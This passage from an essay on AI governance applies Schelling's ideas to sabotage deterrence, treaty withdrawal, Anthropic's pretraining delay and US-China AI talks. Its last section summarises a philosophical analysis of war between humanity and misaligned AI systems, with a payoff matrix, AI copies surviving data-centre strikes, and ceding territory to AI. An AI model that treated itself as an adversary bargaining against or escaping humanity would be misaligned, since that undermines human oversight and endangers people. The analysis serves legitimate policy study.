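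Defenders of MAIM could reply that uncertainty also deters, because a developer who doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it. For example, the United States is deliberately vague about whether it would fight for Taiwan. But a Chinese invasion would be unmistakable, whereas under MAIM it is unclear which acts would provoke a response.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly. MIRI concedes that this is a limited sample and that a cautious government might give up a project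 if it thought a rival was likely enough to wreck it.

If sabotage only causes delay, a government would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, such as targets unrelated to AI. MIRI considers this far more dangerous. An attack on a power grid in response to a training run would be the kind of reply Schelling distrusted.

Covert sabotage is also hard to distinguish from an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable enough to disguise many attacks, but a developer who mistakes an attack for a software bug receives no warning. A developer whose training fails because of a real bug might also blame a foreign government and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. A published policy could achieve that, but nobody could use it to determine whether a particular failure was an attack.

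MIRI would set the limit earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. This fits MIRI's aim of stopping advanced AI altogether, and it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. But it is also more practical, for the same reason that Washington found a border easier to enforce than a rule about "military targets".

### Leaving an agreement, openly or in secret

Finke considers a case where the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing used in training but cannot switch off each other's data centres. A government that broke the agreement would face only minor material penalties, so it would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Finke adds that reputation matters most if countries with and without advanced AI still gain by trading with each other, which is uncertain.

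A secret breach doesn't harm a government's reputation until somebody discovers it, so governments may be tempted to cheat. Giving them a legal way out of the agreement can reduce that temptation. Finke argues that members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs, especially since their view of AI may change quickly.

The arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed mostly explain how a single member can leave, and don't list conditions that would end the whole treaty. Finke recommends a similar clause for AI, which would let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement might get enough chips to catch up, but the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to stay ahead. Roughly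 seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice.

When a government withdraws openly, the other members at least know when the restraint will end. They may still dispute the withdrawal, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a government that plans to leave can stockpile chips before it gives notice. Finke sees a similar problem with an agreement that expires, because developers who expect no renewal would spend the final months preparing to race.

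Finke proposes creating a new organisation at the start and giving it a fixed period to work out when developers could safely go further. The cap would then rise in stages. Members would have a reason to stay, because they could expect to go further without breaking the cap. But they would have to accept the organisation's judgment, and each might weigh the risks of unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently.

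### When one company waits

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted the time for work on security and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend). Smaller experiments would continue.

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days. If the wait is exactly six weeks, each week of it postpones those abilities by eight to twelve hours.

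One-sided restraint can start a tacit bargain even if it achieves little at first. American bombers' restraint at the Yalu began that way. On this view, whether anyone follows Anthropic's example matters more than the extra days.

But Anthropic's delay has no landmark like the river where the bombers kept stopping. Anthropic is due to start pretraining in January whether or not anyone else has waited, so a competitor that copied the delay would get no further restraint in return. A competitor could also reasonably conclude that Anthropic needed six weeks to improve its security and would have delayed anyway.

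It is even harder for Beijing to read the delay as an American offer. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. A Chinese official who compared the two statements would probably take Bessent's as US policy and Anthropic's as one company's decision.

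The delay is short, so other companies could match it without losing much. If several of them waited before each new model, they might come to expect it of one another. The delay would be a more persuasive opening move if Anthropic said how it would respond to its competitors, for example by waiting longer next time if they waited too.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Zhou Enlai had to send his 1950 warning through the Indian ambassador. China and the United States now have more direct ways to talk about AI.

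*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington a view of China's progress and weaknesses. This gives each side a reason to attend but also to say little. The first dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

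Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

The American and Chinese announcements used different names for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it artificial intelligence. The difference may be only stylistic, but a limit on "super intelligence" could be much narrower than a limit on AI.

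Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries would share testing methods and set up direct alerts for serious incidents at their next dialogue, in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could be useful because a cap on perplexity, for example, would need a common test.

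Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later presented their agreement on human involvement in military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements, and said that competition over AI would not affect it. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

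The channel would help most after an accident. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington could explain the accident before Beijing mistook it for an attack. The channel would do much less to reveal a deliberate breach, because a government hiding a project would not report it.

### Limits between people and AI systems

The limits discussed so far are ones governments would set for each other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Schelling's ideas to a war between humanity and AI systems whose abilities are roughly human and whose goals conflict with ours.

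Goldstein models the choice between total and limited war as a game. The first number in each cell is humanity's payoff and the second is the AI systems' payoff.

| | AI systems fight a total war | AI systems fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humanity fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but neither wants to be the only one. If q is the chance that the AI systems hold back, humanity's expected payoff is 0.4q from a limited war and 0.1(1 − q) + 0.3q from a total one. The limited war is better only if q is more than one half. The AI systems face the same calculation, so each side has reason to hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

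In wars between people, focal points help create that confidence. Goldstein argues that many of them depend on the two sides having similar things to lose. An army may spare the enemy's cities because it wants its own spared, but AI systems might have no cities, territory or civilians. Biological weapons would not harm them, so a ban on these weapons would protect only people. Some of their data centres might be inside human cities, where an attack on the machines would also kill people nearby. The two sides would also have no earlier wars to look back on.

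The Korean War suggests that the things each side spares don't have to match closely. The United States spared airfields in Manchuria, while its opponents spared ships and bases in Japan. Similarly, people could in principle leave certain data centres running in exchange for AI systems leaving the water supply alone.

AI systems that learned from human writing might also be good at guessing what people find obvious. Such a system might well choose Grand Central Station at noon if asked to meet a stranger in New York. But a system that can recognise a limit also needs a reason to keep to it. If it has copies elsewhere, it may lose little when people destroy a data centre, and the payoffs in Goldstein's table may not describe its position at all.

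Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities. Designers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate. Governments could publish a "price list" that matched each human city with a particular cluster of computers. Goldstein takes the idea of a price list from the physicist Leo Szilard. Governments could even give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war might stop at its border.

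Territory would give AI systems something to lose, but also somewhere to build more computers. That might make them stronger, and Goldstein warns elsewhere in the paper that a bargain is hard to keep if it makes one side stronger.
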